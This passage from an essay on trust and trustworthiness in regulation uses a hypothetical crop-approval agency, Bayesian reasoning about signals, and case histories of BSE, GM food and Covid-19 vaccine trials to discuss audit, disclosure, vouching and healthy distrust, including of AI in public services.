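Suppose, for illustration, that the chain would save one unit of money by skipping its own tests and lose four if it had to recall an unsafe product. With G = 1 and L = 4, the threshold is 4/5, so the chain should accept the approvals only if it thinks the agency is more than 80% likely to be trustworthy. Coleman notes that this probability, p, is often the least certain of the three quantities. Information is useful because it can move the estimate of p well above or below the threshold.

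Many people want better odds than Coleman's formula requires. *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2003) compared the choice to trust a stranger with a gamble that had the same structure. Participants demanded a higher probability of a good outcome to trust a person than to take the gamble, which suggests that people want to avoid betrayal itself, as well as the loss of money. The formula can account for this if L includes the distress of feeling betrayed, but then two people with the same money at risk may reasonably have different thresholds.

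Suppose the chain knows nothing about the agency and starts with a probability of 0.5. It then finds that the agency has published a code of ethics. If 90% of trustworthy agencies publish one and 60% of untrustworthy agencies do too, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.60

If there were 100 trustworthy and 100 untrustworthy agencies, 90 of the trustworthy ones and 60 of the untrustworthy ones would have a code, so 90 of the 150 agencies with codes would be trustworthy. Having a code therefore raises the chance that an agency is trustworthy from 50% to 60%, but this is not enough, because the chain would lose one unit on average if it accepted the approvals now.

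Next, suppose the agency lets outside scientists rerun any of its tests without notice, and that 80% of trustworthy agencies and 10% of untrustworthy ones would allow this. Starting again from 0.5, the probability that the agency is trustworthy rises to 0.80 / 0.90, or about 0.89, above the threshold. Fewer trustworthy agencies give this access than publish a code, but access is much better evidence because so few untrustworthy agencies give it. Trustworthy agencies are eight times as likely as untrustworthy ones to give access, but only one and a half times as likely to publish a code. From an even start, a signal needs a ratio of more than four to exceed the 80% threshold.

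The chain's initial estimate also matters. After a scandal, it might put the probability that the agency is trustworthy at only 0.2. The offer of access would raise that to about 0.67, which is still too low. An agency with a bad reputation may therefore need to provide far stronger evidence than its rivals, even if it has reformed.

The absence of a weak signal can be more informative than its presence. Of the 100 trustworthy agencies, 10 have no code of ethics, compared with 40 of the 100 untrustworthy ones, so an agency without a code has only a 20% chance of being trustworthy. The chain therefore has good reason to be suspicious of an agency without a code, even though having one is only weak evidence of trustworthiness.

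Weak signals can also add up. Four independent signals, each as weak as the code of ethics, would raise the probability that an organisation deserves trust from 0.5 to about 0.84. But such signals are rarely independent, because one communications department can produce a code of ethics, a mission statement, an annual report and a public pledge.

Sometimes it is better not to ask for a signal. Przepiorka and Diekmann ran laboratory experiments in Britain, Russia and Switzerland in which some participants could pay to signal that they were long-term partners. This option did not increase trust overall and reduced it under some conditions. The researchers think this is because many short-term partners behaved honourably anyway, from unselfish motives. Laboratory games between strangers differ greatly from crop regulation, but the result is a reason not to demand costly proof from people who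 mostly deserve trust already.

### O'Neill on audit and transparency

Governments have tried to provide better evidence by setting targets for public bodies, auditing them and requiring them to publish more. In her lecture on auditing, O'Neill says that such systems should give institutions a reason to behave well and help the public judge whether to trust them. She thinks many fail at one or both.

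Organisations can often meet targets without getting better at what the targets are meant to measure. In the Reith Lectures, O'Neill argues that officials choose performance indicators because they are easy to measure and control, although even the people who devise them know they are at best surrogates for the real goals. A school can improve its results by switching to an easier exam, and a hospital can shorten its waiting list by concentrating on certain procedures, whatever the medical priorities. In Spence's framework, they have found an easy way to send a signal that was meant to be difficult. If the government judged the crop agency by the number of farms its inspectors visited, they could visit the ones nearest the office.

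Targets also take time away from the work they are supposed to improve. O'Neill gives the example of the police, who bring fewer criminals to court because the procedures for preparing cases are so demanding. Some targets conflict. Hospitals must treat emergencies first, but they face criticism for postponing other operations, and they don't have the spare capacity to do both. She also says that although governments publish league tables in the public's name, the real demands come from regulators, departments and funders.

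Institutional reports meant for the public are often too long and technical for most readers. League tables are easy to read, but those that count top grades give an A the same weight in every subject, and many people doubt that these grades are equivalent. O'Neill also criticises the consent forms that doctors and medical researchers must give to patients. Many patients sign forms they cannot understand, and the signature protects the doctor from liability. A simpler, honest account might earn more trust, but it would not meet the official standard.

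Onora O'Neill's *Trust and Transparency* accepts that openness destroys secrecy but says it may not limit deception, which damages trust more. In her last Reith Lecture for the BBC, she goes further and suggests that zeal for transparency may encourage deception. For example, a seed company could bury one bad trial in ten thousand pages of data and truthfully claim to have published everything. Reviewers might also stop writing down their doubts if they knew that journalists would read their notes.

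O'Neill proposes instead "more intelligent accountability", which would support good conduct and give non-experts evidence they can understand. She leaves the details open because they would vary by field. Her sock shop is a simple model because any customer can test the returns policy by taking back a pair of socks. Britain's food hygiene ratings, which score restaurants from 0 to 5 after an inspection, are also easy to understand, though diners still depend on the inspector. The crop agency could publish a plain-language page on each approval, stating which tests it relied on, what objections its reviewers raised and how it answered those objections.

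O'Neill's argument from opinion polls is weaker than her others. She observes that polls generally reported falling trust during the same decades in which governments strengthened accountability, and she suspects that governments chose the wrong remedy. But she also doubts that such polls show much about whom people trust. Even if trust did fall, audits may have exposed failures that institutions used to hide, in which case some of the lost trust had been misplaced.

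### The case for disclosure

A former public-sector inspector made this last point in a reply to O'Neill on BBC Radio 4's *Taking Issue* (2002). The inspector thought the public services had left problems unaddressed for years, so that people suffered and trust collapsed, as in the scandal over children's heart operations in Bristol. The inspector argued that taxpayers deserve to know how well the services they fund and use are working, and that good schools and hospitals have nothing to fear from inspectors. The inspector agreed with O'Neill that professionals felt demoralised, but blamed ministers who meddled in daily decisions.

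Even good institutions can have reason to fear exposure, because a good school can look bad on a badly chosen measure. But exposure is useful even if the public does not understand every report, because managers have to act when there is "nowhere to hide", as the inspector put it.

Defenders of disclosure can also answer O'Neill's complaint that most people cannot use the information. It may be enough for a few competitors, journalists or scientists to understand the documents, provided that others hear what they find. O'Neill's plain-language summaries need such readers too, because whoever writes a summary decides what to leave out. A captured crop agency that published only its one-page accounts could make them very reassuring, but if it also published the test data, a hostile expert could show that a summary was misleading.

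Disclosure is most useful when the organisation cannot choose what to disclose. TIGTech's *Evidence of Trustworthiness* reports that citizens feel more protected when regulators publish all breaches of the rules, and much less so when they publish only the big ones. This preference is sensible because a regulator that chooses which breaches to publish can leave out the embarrassing ones, although feeling protected does not guarantee being protected. Alfano and Huijts report that in the Dutch carbon storage project, the authorities faced questions in parliament after claims that a professor's critical report had been kept out of the decision-making.

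The two sides disagree less than they seem to. O'Neill objects to indiscriminate transparency but not to openness itself, and she rejects "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". A short account that laypeople can follow, backed by a full record that specialists can use to challenge it, would meet most of her demands and most of the inspector's. Producing both would cost more than producing either alone, and laypeople would still have to trust specialists about what the record contains.

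### Vouching and chains of trust

Relying on a specialist's word is often the only practical option. Alfano and Huijts define vouching as making yourself accountable if another party proves untrustworthy. If a consumer association vouches for the crop agency, a shopper who trusts the association on food safety has some reason to trust the agency, though not a conclusive one.

There are two arguments for relying on an association's recommendation of a crop-testing agency. First, people who are competent in a field tend to be better than average at judging others' competence in it, so the association's scientists can probably recognise good crop testing. Second, if the association really cares about shoppers' safety, it would defeat its own purpose by sending them to an agency it expected to betray them, though it could still make an honest mistake.

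Trust can pass through several parties. Coleman describes a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned the London bank Hambros one Friday afternoon because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship until he paid £200,000. The Hambros manager messaged an Amsterdam bank, which promised the shipyard the money within minutes. The Dutch bank did not need to trust the shipowner because it trusted Hambros, which knew him.

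Longer chains are weaker. If each party judges the next correctly nine times in ten, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that every judgement is right is 0.81 for two judgements and 0.73 for three. With the supermarket's threshold of 0.8, one extra link could change the decision. The last party might be trustworthy even if somebody in the chain judged badly, so the chance that it is trustworthy is somewhat higher than these figures. Mistakes are also hard to trace. Alfano and Huijts imagine an employee who passes part of a job to a subcontractor whom the boss distrusts. When the boss finds out, the employee loses the boss's trust as well.

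How much weight an assurance deserves depends partly on what the party giving it stands to lose. Coleman distinguishes advisers, who risk only their credibility, from guarantors, who lose resources if the trusted party defaults. Hambros was a guarantor because it owed the Dutch bank £200,000 whether or not the shipowner paid. Other parties appear to vouch for someone without taking on any such risk. The SEC never guaranteed Madoff's honesty, but investors treated its failure to find fraud as a guarantee.

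Those who vouch for an organisation are much less reliable when they depend on it. O'Neill jokes that, for a manager, a good auditor "comes promptly, signs anything, and goes away". A manager who can choose the auditor can look for one like that. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, paid Arthur Andersen both to audit its accounts and to advise it as a consultant. Investors who relied on the audit were trusting a firm that had a great deal to lose by upsetting Enron.

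Such payments do little to weaken Alfano and Huijts's first argument, because a paid auditor may be as skilled as any other, but they undermine the second. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to care about the client's wishes, and the outsiders who rely on the audit cannot offer a competing fee. Concern for reputation may keep the auditor honest, but only if outsiders are likely to discover a bad audit and the damage would cost the auditor more than the contract is worth. A reputation for leniency may also attract clients.

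Paying an auditor threatens the auditor's independence when the client can also choose or dismiss them. Learner drivers pay for their driving tests, but they cannot choose a lenient examiner or dismiss a strict one. Similarly, an organisation can pay into a fund from which somebody else appoints its auditor. Other kinds of dependence are harder to remove. An auditor may hope for a job with the client, or need the client's cooperation to see any documents. Outside evaluators of AI companies can face the same pressures.

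### Which evidence is hardest to fake?

Spence's test gives a rough ranking of the evidence that organisations usually offer. The table runs from the easiest to fake to the hardest.

| Evidence | How an untrustworthy organisation can fake it | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | Make them and break them | Specific terms and a date |
| Disclosures | Omit or bury damaging facts | A fixed rule about what to publish |
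| Audits | Hire a lenient auditor or limit what the auditor examines | Someone else appointing and paying the auditor |
| Penalties | Accept a penalty that it expects to escape or can easily afford | Likely detection and a penalty larger than the gain from cheating |
| Independent access | Prepare false records or hide what visitors do not know to ask about | Unannounced visits, records held elsewhere and freedom to publish |

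The order holds for typical cases, but a strict audit is better evidence than a trivial fine. Promises come first, as the weakest evidence, because anyone can make them. They can even reduce trust. Alfano and Huijts cite research by Terwel and colleagues in which people trusted companies less when the companies gave environmental reasons for storing carbon dioxide than when they gave reasons that fitted their presumed motives. A promise becomes more useful once its deadline has passed, because outsiders can then see whether the organisation kept it.

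Agreeing to a penalty is stronger evidence of trustworthiness than passing an ordinary audit because the penalty falls mainly on organisations that misbehave, as with the car dealer's guarantee. But even a large penalty is weak evidence if misconduct is unlikely to be caught. If a company would gain £2 million by hiding a bad trial and faces a £10 million fine with a one in twenty chance of getting caught, the expected fine is only £500,000, so a dishonest company could accept those terms and still expect to profit. Fining public regulators is also awkward because taxpayers ultimately pay. Sanctions on individual officials would be more convincing, though they might make officials too cautious about granting approvals.

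Independent access is the hardest kind of evidence to fake because outsiders decide what to look at. Madoff invented account statements for his clients, but he had no control over the clearing institution's records, which would have exposed him if the SEC had acted on what it learned from them. This access works only if the people who have it are competent and follow up on what they find. Few shoppers could inspect a crop agency themselves, so they usually get even the best evidence from someone else, and they still need to know whom that person depends on.

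## Should governance aim for more trust?

Suppose a poll finds that only a third of shoppers trust the crop agency, and the minister responsible for it has £5 million to spend. The minister could fund an advertising campaign, more scientists, or a consumer group that would recheck the agency's decisions and help shoppers challenge them. The choice depends on the minister's aim, and people disagree about whether that should be more trust, a more trustworthy agency, a better match between trust and trustworthiness, or more protection for those who distrust the agency.

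### The case for more trust

Trust saves people from having to check things themselves. A supermarket chain that trusts a regulator does not pay for its own tests, and a farmer who trusts it follows its advice without waiting for an inspector. *Trust and Distrust in Regulatory Governance* (Maggetti, Papadopoulos and Guaschino, 2023) summarises the findings of TiGRE, a research project on trust in regulators in nine countries. It agrees that trust makes collaboration easier and lowers transaction costs, meaning the time and money people spend making and enforcing agreements. It also points out that people who think a regulator is incompetent lose a way of judging the companies it oversees.

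Trust may also help useful technology spread. *Artificial intelligence technology, public trust, and effective governance* (2025) argues that governments need public trust to govern any emerging technology effectively. According to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, computer scientists try to build AI that people will trust, so that more people adopt it. Governments often reason similarly. The European Union wants trustworthy AI partly to encourage adoption, and the EU research call that TiGRE answered treated declining trust in institutions as a primary concern.

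This argument is most persuasive when refusing a technology harms other people, as refusing the MMR vaccine does. But it depends on the trusted party being trustworthy. The supermarket saves by skipping its own tests only if those tests would have found no problems. If the agency serves the industry it regulates, a successful advertising campaign would help unsafe crops reach more people.

### Trustworthiness first

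On O'Neill's view, the minister should improve the agency and worry less about the poll. Maggetti and Busuioc (2025), in *Worthy of Trust?*, apply similar reasoning to AI in public services. They complain that the debate is full of ways to raise citizens' trust, often with little regard to whether the systems deserve it. They warn of "manufactured trust", which does not reflect how well a system works.

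When an agency behaves better, it protects even people who never hear about it. If it hires a toxicologist who catches a dangerous crop, shoppers are safer whether or not they trust the agency.

The assumption that trust will follow reform is doubtful. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz, in *Trust and Distrust*, cites Trudy Govier's observation that when we distrust people, we tend to interpret even their good behaviour as misleading. A reformed agency might therefore stay distrusted for years, and shoppers would go on avoiding safe crops they would have liked. This is a reason to give people evidence of the reform, but not to advertise before reforming.

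### Watchful trust

A third group of writers wants trust to match trustworthiness and people to keep checking that it does. *Conditional Values* reports that a 2026 article by Busuioc and Maggetti rejects maximising trust as an unqualified goal and favours trust calibrated to demonstrated trustworthiness. In *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, Maggetti (2026) contrasts "blind trust" with "watchful trust", meaning trust tempered by vigilant oversight. He also draws on a 2024 paper he wrote with Lahusen and Slavkovik when he separates the trustworthiness of an algorithm from that of the officials who use it and the institutions that regulate it. For example, a welfare office could have accurate software but staff who approve its recommendations without reading them, so trust in the software would not justify trust in the office.

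The TiGRE project provides some evidence for watchful trust. Its researchers surveyed about 1,400 insiders in food safety, finance and data protection, including regulators, legislators, companies and interest groups. Many said they trusted their national regulator but remained watchful for anything it did that might harm them. Verhoest, Maggetti and colleagues (2025) analysed these data in *How trust matters for the performance and legitimacy of regulatory regimes*. They found that insiders rated a regime's performance higher where trust and watchfulness went together, but were more willing to accept its procedures and decisions as legitimate where trust was high and watchfulness low.

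The TiGRE researchers treat watchfulness as the form distrust takes when people cannot leave a relationship. It is milder than ordinary distrust, because a watchful person need not have concluded that the regulator will fail. D'Cruz thinks nobody can trust and distrust the same person in the same matter, but someone can trust an agency's laboratory while watching the agency's dealings with its largest payer.

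The survey supports public scrutiny less strongly than it first appears to, because it measured how well insiders thought regulation worked, which may differ from how well it protected anyone. The insiders' watchfulness was also self-interested. A seed company, for example, might watch the regulator closely to protect its profits rather than shoppers. The project found that insiders who were in frequent contact tended to trust each other more, and Maggetti and colleagues therefore recommend regular contact. They also want regulators to hear from a balanced range of groups, which matters because friendliness with companies is one of the conditions for regulatory capture.

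Shoppers lack the time and expertise to watch the crop agency themselves, so somebody has to do it for them. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's idea that democracies create trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections and courts, for example, act as insurance for people who risk trusting officials. Similarly, shoppers could trust the crop agency at less risk if a consumer group had the money and legal right to challenge it.

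### Protecting distrust

Other writers value distrust for its own sake or for the protection it gives, and would not want the minister to treat it as a problem to solve. Hardin says that political and economic liberalism began with distrust. If officials tend to favor themselves, the people whose interests they might sacrifice have good reason to be suspicious. Thinkers such as James Madison designed governments to limit this abuse. Maggetti cites Hardin, Sztompka and the political theorist Mark Warren for the view that distrust helps keep institutions in check when it works through proper oversight.

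D'Cruz describes Meena Krishnamurthy's account of why Martin Luther King distrusted white moderates. King thought they had the right reasons to support racial justice but that fear and inertia kept them passive. He was confident they would not act justly on their own, and Krishnamurthy argues that this distrust was a safeguard against white tyranny. A movement that expects no help has reason to organise rather than wait. Erich Matthes goes further, arguing that refusing to rely on representatives who will probably break their commitments is a way of participating in democracy, even when it prevents no particular abuse.

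The same reasoning can apply to a technology that works well. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that good design should not convince people to trust an AI system if they have good reason to think someone is using it against their interests. A tenant might accept that a landlord's software predicts late payment accurately and still distrust it because the landlord uses it to decide whom to evict.

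But distrust is often misplaced. According to D'Cruz, Karen Jones argues that distrust can persist even when we sincerely believe someone is trustworthy, and that it can spread from one memorable case to a whole group. Her example is young Black men in the United States, whom police often stop when they are doing nothing suspicious. Distrust can also be self-fulfilling, because people who are always suspected have fewer chances to prove themselves and less reason to try.

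Governance should not protect every kind of distrust, because a shop guard who follows Black customers around is also acting on distrust. It is more useful to protect ways for less powerful people to act on their doubts, such as a right to refuse, a second opinion or an independent appeal. People can use these without an official first deciding whether their doubts are reasonable.

### Covid-19 vaccine trials and Black Americans

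In 2020, researchers testing Covid-19 vaccines in the United States wanted more Black volunteers. In *Trustworthiness before Trust*, Rueben Warren, Lachlan Forrow and colleagues (2020) wrote that a critical barrier was many Black Americans' "deep and justified lack of trust" in the health system and particularly in clinical research. They traced this distrust to centuries of racist exploitation by American doctors and researchers, beginning long before the Tuskegee syphilis study that people often cite as its source. In that study, investigators withheld treatment from hundreds of Black men to observe the course of the disease.

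Rueben Warren and colleagues conclude that clinicians, investigators and drug companies must show that they are trustworthy, with evidence strong enough to overcome this history. This is hard for the same reason that a scandal makes the crop agency's task harder. If volunteers used the supermarket's 80% threshold, those who started out only 20% confident that researchers are trustworthy would need evidence that trustworthy researchers are sixteen times as likely to provide as untrustworthy ones. If they started at 50%, four times as likely would be enough.

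People also had more recent reasons for doubt. *Confidence and Hesitancy During the Early Roll-out of COVID-19 Vaccines*, a review of the research, cites a 2016 study in which many white medical students wrongly believed that African Americans tolerate pain better. It also reports that Black participants' hesitancy had more to do with the government's motives than with its competence. An advertisement praising the scientists' skill would not have addressed that concern about motives.

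The evidence people had justified this distrust, but that does not mean the teams running these trials were untrustworthy. The vaccines turned out to be highly effective, so people who refused them because of past abuses lost protection.

Even so, asking Black Americans to be more trusting would have put the burden on the wrong people and solved only part of the problem. *Factors Associated With Racial/Ethnic Group–Based Medical Mistrust* reports a survey in which mistrust accounted for only part of the association between being Black and refusing the trials or the vaccine. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, objects in *Black Health Care Workers Create Campaign to Inform Black Community* to treating mistrust as the cause of unequal health, since trust does not pay for prescriptions. *Strategies That Promote Equity in COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake for Black Communities* recommends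 acknowledging past and present racism as a justifiable reason for mistrust before offering any information about the vaccine. In Relias Media's *Research World Can Help Build Trust Among Minorities*, Rueben Warren advises researchers to build relationships with a community before they need something from it.

### Can trusting people make them trustworthy?

Trust may sometimes come before trustworthiness, although the discussion so far has assumed the reverse. A shopkeeper who gives a new employee the keys to the till may make the employee more honest. H.J.N. Horsburgh used the term "therapeutic trust" for relying on people in order to strengthen their trustworthiness and give them a chance to develop morally.

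D'Cruz's discussion suggests that trusting people might make them more trustworthy because they like to be well thought of, come to see themselves as trustworthy by acting that way, and can gain hope from another person's confidence. Pamela Hieronymi adds that this works only if the trusted person thinks the doubts about them are reasonable. An employee with a conviction for theft may be inspired when a shopkeeper trusts them with the keys, but one with a spotless record may be insulted to realise that the shopkeeper is running an experiment.

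Responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in 1992, gives companies a similar chance. Regulators start with persuasion and move to warnings, fines and then the loss of a licence only if a company does not cooperate. This avoids treating honest managers as crooks, which might weaken their own motivation to comply. A company whose scientists take pride in safe products might well respond as the employee does.

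Trust gives a company that could gain from cheating a reason to behave well only if somebody is likely to notice when it doesn't. Suppose a trusted seed company saves £1 million a year through lenient treatment and expects this to last for ten more years. If it could gain £3 million by hiding a bad trial, and the only penalty were the loss of this £10 million, cheating would pay whenever the chance of getting caught was below 30%. The company might have honest staff, but managers who thought only about profit would overrule them.

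Responsive regulation is therefore best suited to breaches that show up quickly, such as missing paperwork. It works less well if an allergen causes illness ten years after approval, because by then it is too late to start with a warning. The regulator's position also differs morally from the shopkeeper's, because trusting a company risks the safety of people who had no say, whereas the shopkeeper risks the shop's own money. D'Cruz raises this worry about Gandhi's advice that brave people should disdain distrust, asking what right we have to be brave on behalf of others in more precarious positions.

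Researchers have not settled when regulators should extend trust. *Trust and regulation* (Verhoest, Redert and colleagues, 2025) notes that trust and regulation may erode, replace or reinforce each other. According to Verhoest's *Trust-based regulation*, little is known about when those involved, including the regulated companies, consider trust-based regulation legitimate.

### Which mistake costs more?

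Trusting an untrustworthy company and distrusting a trustworthy one are both mistakes, and a policy that reduces one may increase the other. Imagine 100 seed companies, of which 80 are trustworthy. Shoppers trust half of the trustworthy companies and a fifth of the others, so they trust 40 trustworthy companies and 4 untrustworthy ones. Each trustworthy company they trust brings a benefit of 1, and each untrustworthy one brings a loss of L.

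The minister could pay for a campaign that persuades shoppers to trust half of the companies they now refuse, whether or not those refusals were mistaken. A second policy would reform half of the bad companies without anyone noticing. A third would give shoppers better evidence, so they would trust 20 more good companies and 2 fewer bad ones.

| Policy | Good companies trusted | Bad companies trusted | Net benefit if L = 1 | Net benefit if L = 4 |
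|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 4 | 36 | 24 |
| Campaign for trust | 60 | 12 | 48 | 12 |
| Unnoticed reform | 42 | 2 | 40 | 34 |
| Better evidence | 60 | 2 | 58 | 52 |

The campaign adds 20 good companies and 8 bad ones, so it helps shoppers only if L is below 2.5. The minister should probably run the advertisements if the bad companies' tomatoes are just disappointing, but if they put people in hospital, the campaign does more harm than good. Better evidence gives better results in both columns, but only because the example assumes shoppers can get and use it, which is often the hardest part.

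How common each mistake is also matters. If only 40 of the 100 companies were trustworthy and shoppers judged them as well as before, the campaign would add 10 good companies and 24 bad ones, so it would be worthwhile only if L were below about 0.42. The result depends on the share of trustworthy companies among those that people currently refuse, which is lower than the share among all companies if people have any skill at judging. A general appeal for trust therefore achieves less as the public gets better at distinguishing trustworthy companies from untrustworthy ones.

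Losses also vary between people. A shopper with a severe allergy has a much higher L than one without, so the same campaign could benefit one and endanger the other. Also, someone who trusts a bad company may eventually discover the mistake, but someone who avoids a good one may never learn what they missed. This is a reason to try things when any harm would be small and quick to appear, but a poor reason when the harm would be severe or take decades to notice.

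Maggetti uses two Soviet emergencies to argue that whether humans or automated systems have final authority should depend on which error would do more harm. In 1983, an early-warning system reported five American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, rightly judged it a false alarm. Nuclear war could have followed if he had believed the system, so Maggetti would give humans the final say in such cases. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators had disabled two automatic shutdown circuits that might have interfered with a test. Ignoring danger was the more harmful error in that case, so he would consider a shutdown system that operators could not override. He concedes that regulators must in practice deal with both kinds of error at once.

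### Using a service without trusting it

The calculation above assumes that people can refuse, but often they can't. Resigned use means depending on a service without trusting it, because there is no acceptable alternative. A benefits claimant may distrust the software that assesses claims but still need the money. Maggetti notes that opting out of AI in public services is rarely possible and usually puts people at a disadvantage.

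Levels of use are therefore a poor measure of trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) compares two countries that differ in how much people use generative AI. Yet in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, similar shares of Danes (41%) and Romanians (45%) were willing to trust AI. A government that measured the success of its AI policy by counting users could mistake resignation for approval. Kogan Page's *How Technology Governance Can Solve AI’s Digital Trust Problem* even argues that trust in AI falls as use rises, because people don't believe AI is working in their favour.

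A campaign for trust changes very little for people who cannot refuse. If all shoppers had to use all 100 seed companies, they would receive 80 units of benefit and lose 20L, whatever they thought of the companies. With L at 4, the net benefit would be zero with or without the campaign, while reforming half of the bad companies would raise it to 50. Trust still has some value in these cases, since a claimant who distrusts the benefits office may withhold helpful information or abandon the claim, but most of the harm comes from how the office behaves.

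Resigned users also can't discipline a bad provider in the usual way, by leaving. D'Cruz describes how awkward it is to complain to someone you have to rely on, since showing distrust may alienate them and hiding it is difficult. A company that distrusts its regulator can hire lawyers, but a claimant may fear that a complaint will delay the next payment. A right to have a person reconsider a decision, and an appeal to a separate body that can overturn it, would help claimants challenge the office without having to trust it first.

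## What do earlier technologies show about rules and public trust?

If trustworthy governance earns trust, people should trust the bodies that oversee a technology more when those bodies do their work well. Genetically modified (GM) food in Europe, embryo research in Britain and the use of patient records by England's National Health Service (NHS) allow a rough check, because all three have long public histories. None is a clean test, which would require trustworthy governance, outsiders who could see that it was trustworthy, and a measure of trust itself rather than of sales or votes.

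### BSE and genetically modified food

GM food reached Europe during a crisis over the safety of beef. In 1986 British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which destroys the brains of cattle. For the next ten years ministers told the public that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger on camera. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new human disease, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which later killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

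A public inquiry into BSE, led by the judge Lord Phillips, published its report in October 2000. It concluded that ministers had not lied. They believed the risk to humans was remote and were so anxious to prevent a panic that they reassured people too much, so the public felt betrayed when the government later announced that BSE had probably spread to humans. The inquiry also found that slaughterhouses had failed for years to follow the rules meant to keep infectious parts of cattle out of food, and that enforcement was poor. The officials were sincere but not trustworthy on food safety, because they didn't make sure that their own precautions were working.

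In February 1996, a month before the BSE announcement, two British supermarkets started selling purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled and cost less than ordinary purée, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million of them over three years. GM soya from the United States arrived later in 1996, but traders mixed it with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained it. The new gene let the plants survive a weedkiller, which helped farmers and the manufacturer, Monsanto, but offered shoppers nothing they would notice. By 1999 supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own brands, and the purée disappeared too. The early sales suggest that shoppers had no fixed objection to the technology, though the purée also arrived before most of the controversy.

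The European Union (EU) responded with stricter rules. It stopped approving new GM crops in 1998 and did not start again until 2004. In the meantime, it passed a directive that limited approvals to ten years and required monitoring after approval. It also passed two regulations that made companies trace GM ingredients and label food containing them, except for accidental traces of up to 0.9%.

According to the World Economic Forum's 2019 article *3 ways to rebuild trust in how we regulate technology*, the EU kept adding requirements, partly to show that its system was trustworthy, and expected trust to follow, but "it did not". The article concludes that a trustworthy framework "does not earn trust by default", and it introduces TIGTech, the project behind the seven drivers of trust, as an attempt to find out why.

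Opposition to GM food outlasted the reforms. In the European Commission's 2010 Eurobarometer survey, fewer than three in ten people wanted GM food to be encouraged. But this result reflects attitudes to the food, and the article includes no measure of trust in the regulators. Someone could trust the EU's scientists to reject dangerous crops and still see no reason to eat approved GM food.

How trustworthy the system looked from outside is also debatable. Member states regularly failed to reach the majority needed to approve or reject a GM food, so the decision passed to the European Commission, which approved it. In 2014 Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's incoming president, complained that the law forced it to authorise GM organisms even when most member states opposed them. People following the news would have seen demanding rules that usually ended in approval over the objections of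 elected governments.

Some opponents of GM crops worried less about safety than about who was in control, so another safety test would have done little to address their objection. A prominent anti-GM campaigner told Sutcliffe that the crops had seemed like a juggernaut with Monsanto in the driving seat, and that the only way to stop a juggernaut was to step in front of it. The campaigner added that ten years of campaigning would not have been worth it for what turned out to be "such a nonevent".

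### The deficit model

Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, spent much of his career criticising the "deficit model". This is the assumption that people oppose a technology because they don't understand it, and will accept it once somebody explains the science.

His best-known evidence comes from sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on their hills. Government scientists expected restrictions on selling the sheep to last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted for decades. The scientists had relied on knowledge of clay soils, which bind caesium, but the hill soils are acid and peaty, so the grass kept absorbing it. They also ignored what the farmers told them about how hill sheep graze. The farmers lost confidence in the experts because they had watched them make a confident mistake,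 and teaching the farmers radiation physics would not have restored that confidence.

Wynne later worked with Claire Marris and others on a study of GM crops that used 55 focus groups in five European countries. The participants knew little genetics, but most of their questions were about who had decided to develop these crops, who would benefit, why nobody had told them before the food was on sale, and whether regulators were strong enough to control large companies. They often cited BSE as an example of how institutions behave when something goes wrong. Their questions were reasonable ones to ask about an organisation's trustworthiness, and information about DNA would not answer them.

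When Nick Allum and colleagues pooled surveys from 40 countries in 2008, they found that people who knew more science tended to be slightly more favourable towards it. Wynne's argument is therefore strongest as an objection to treating ignorance as the whole explanation. He also warned that officials who had given up on the idea of a knowledge deficit were replacing it with a trust deficit, and now saw the public's distrust as the fault to correct. O'Neill makes a similar complaint about campaigns to rebuild trust.

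### GM Nation?

The British government tried consultation instead. In 2002 and 2003 it sponsored, at arm's length, a nationwide public debate called *GM Nation?*, and promised to take the findings into account when deciding whether to allow commercial GM crops. *The origins of the debate*, by Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, describes the exercise as an unprecedented experiment for Britain and connects it with BSE and with officials' preoccupation with "regaining" public trust.

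According to a column in The Independent, Britain's public debate on GM crops involved 675 public meetings and 36,557 feedback forms, and 54% of respondents never wanted the crops grown in Britain. The organisers found widespread mistrust of government and multinational companies. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) reported that participants suspected ministers had already made up their minds and that the debate was "only a camouflage".

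People who attend meetings about GM crops are probably not typical of the public. An independent team from Cardiff University, the University of East Anglia and the Institute of Food Research spent a year evaluating Britain's public debate on GM and concluded that it had exaggerated the strength of anti-GM feeling, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The team's own figures were 36% opposed, 13% in favour and 39% undecided, according to press reports collected in GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*.

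Ipsos' *GM Food* summarises a nationally representative survey of 1,363 people that followed the debate. The survey confirmed the debate participants' concerns but found less outright opposition. It found that 85% thought too little was known about long-term effects on health, and 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate GM food. Yet 56% agreed that GM crops could benefit people in developing countries. Many people seem to have been open to the technology but unwilling to leave its regulation to the government.

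In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize in principle, with conditions, and refused GM beet and oilseed rape after large field trials showed that growing them was worse for wildlife. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks and blamed the conditions. So the participants who thought the outcome was fixed were at least partly wrong, though they could not have known this in 2003.

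A wider change in attitudes may explain some of the distrust. Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* reviews research suggesting that people have become less deferential and more sceptical towards official judgements in general. If that is right, GM food would have met suspicion even without BSE and however carefully the EU had written its rules.

### The EU's new rules on gene-edited plants

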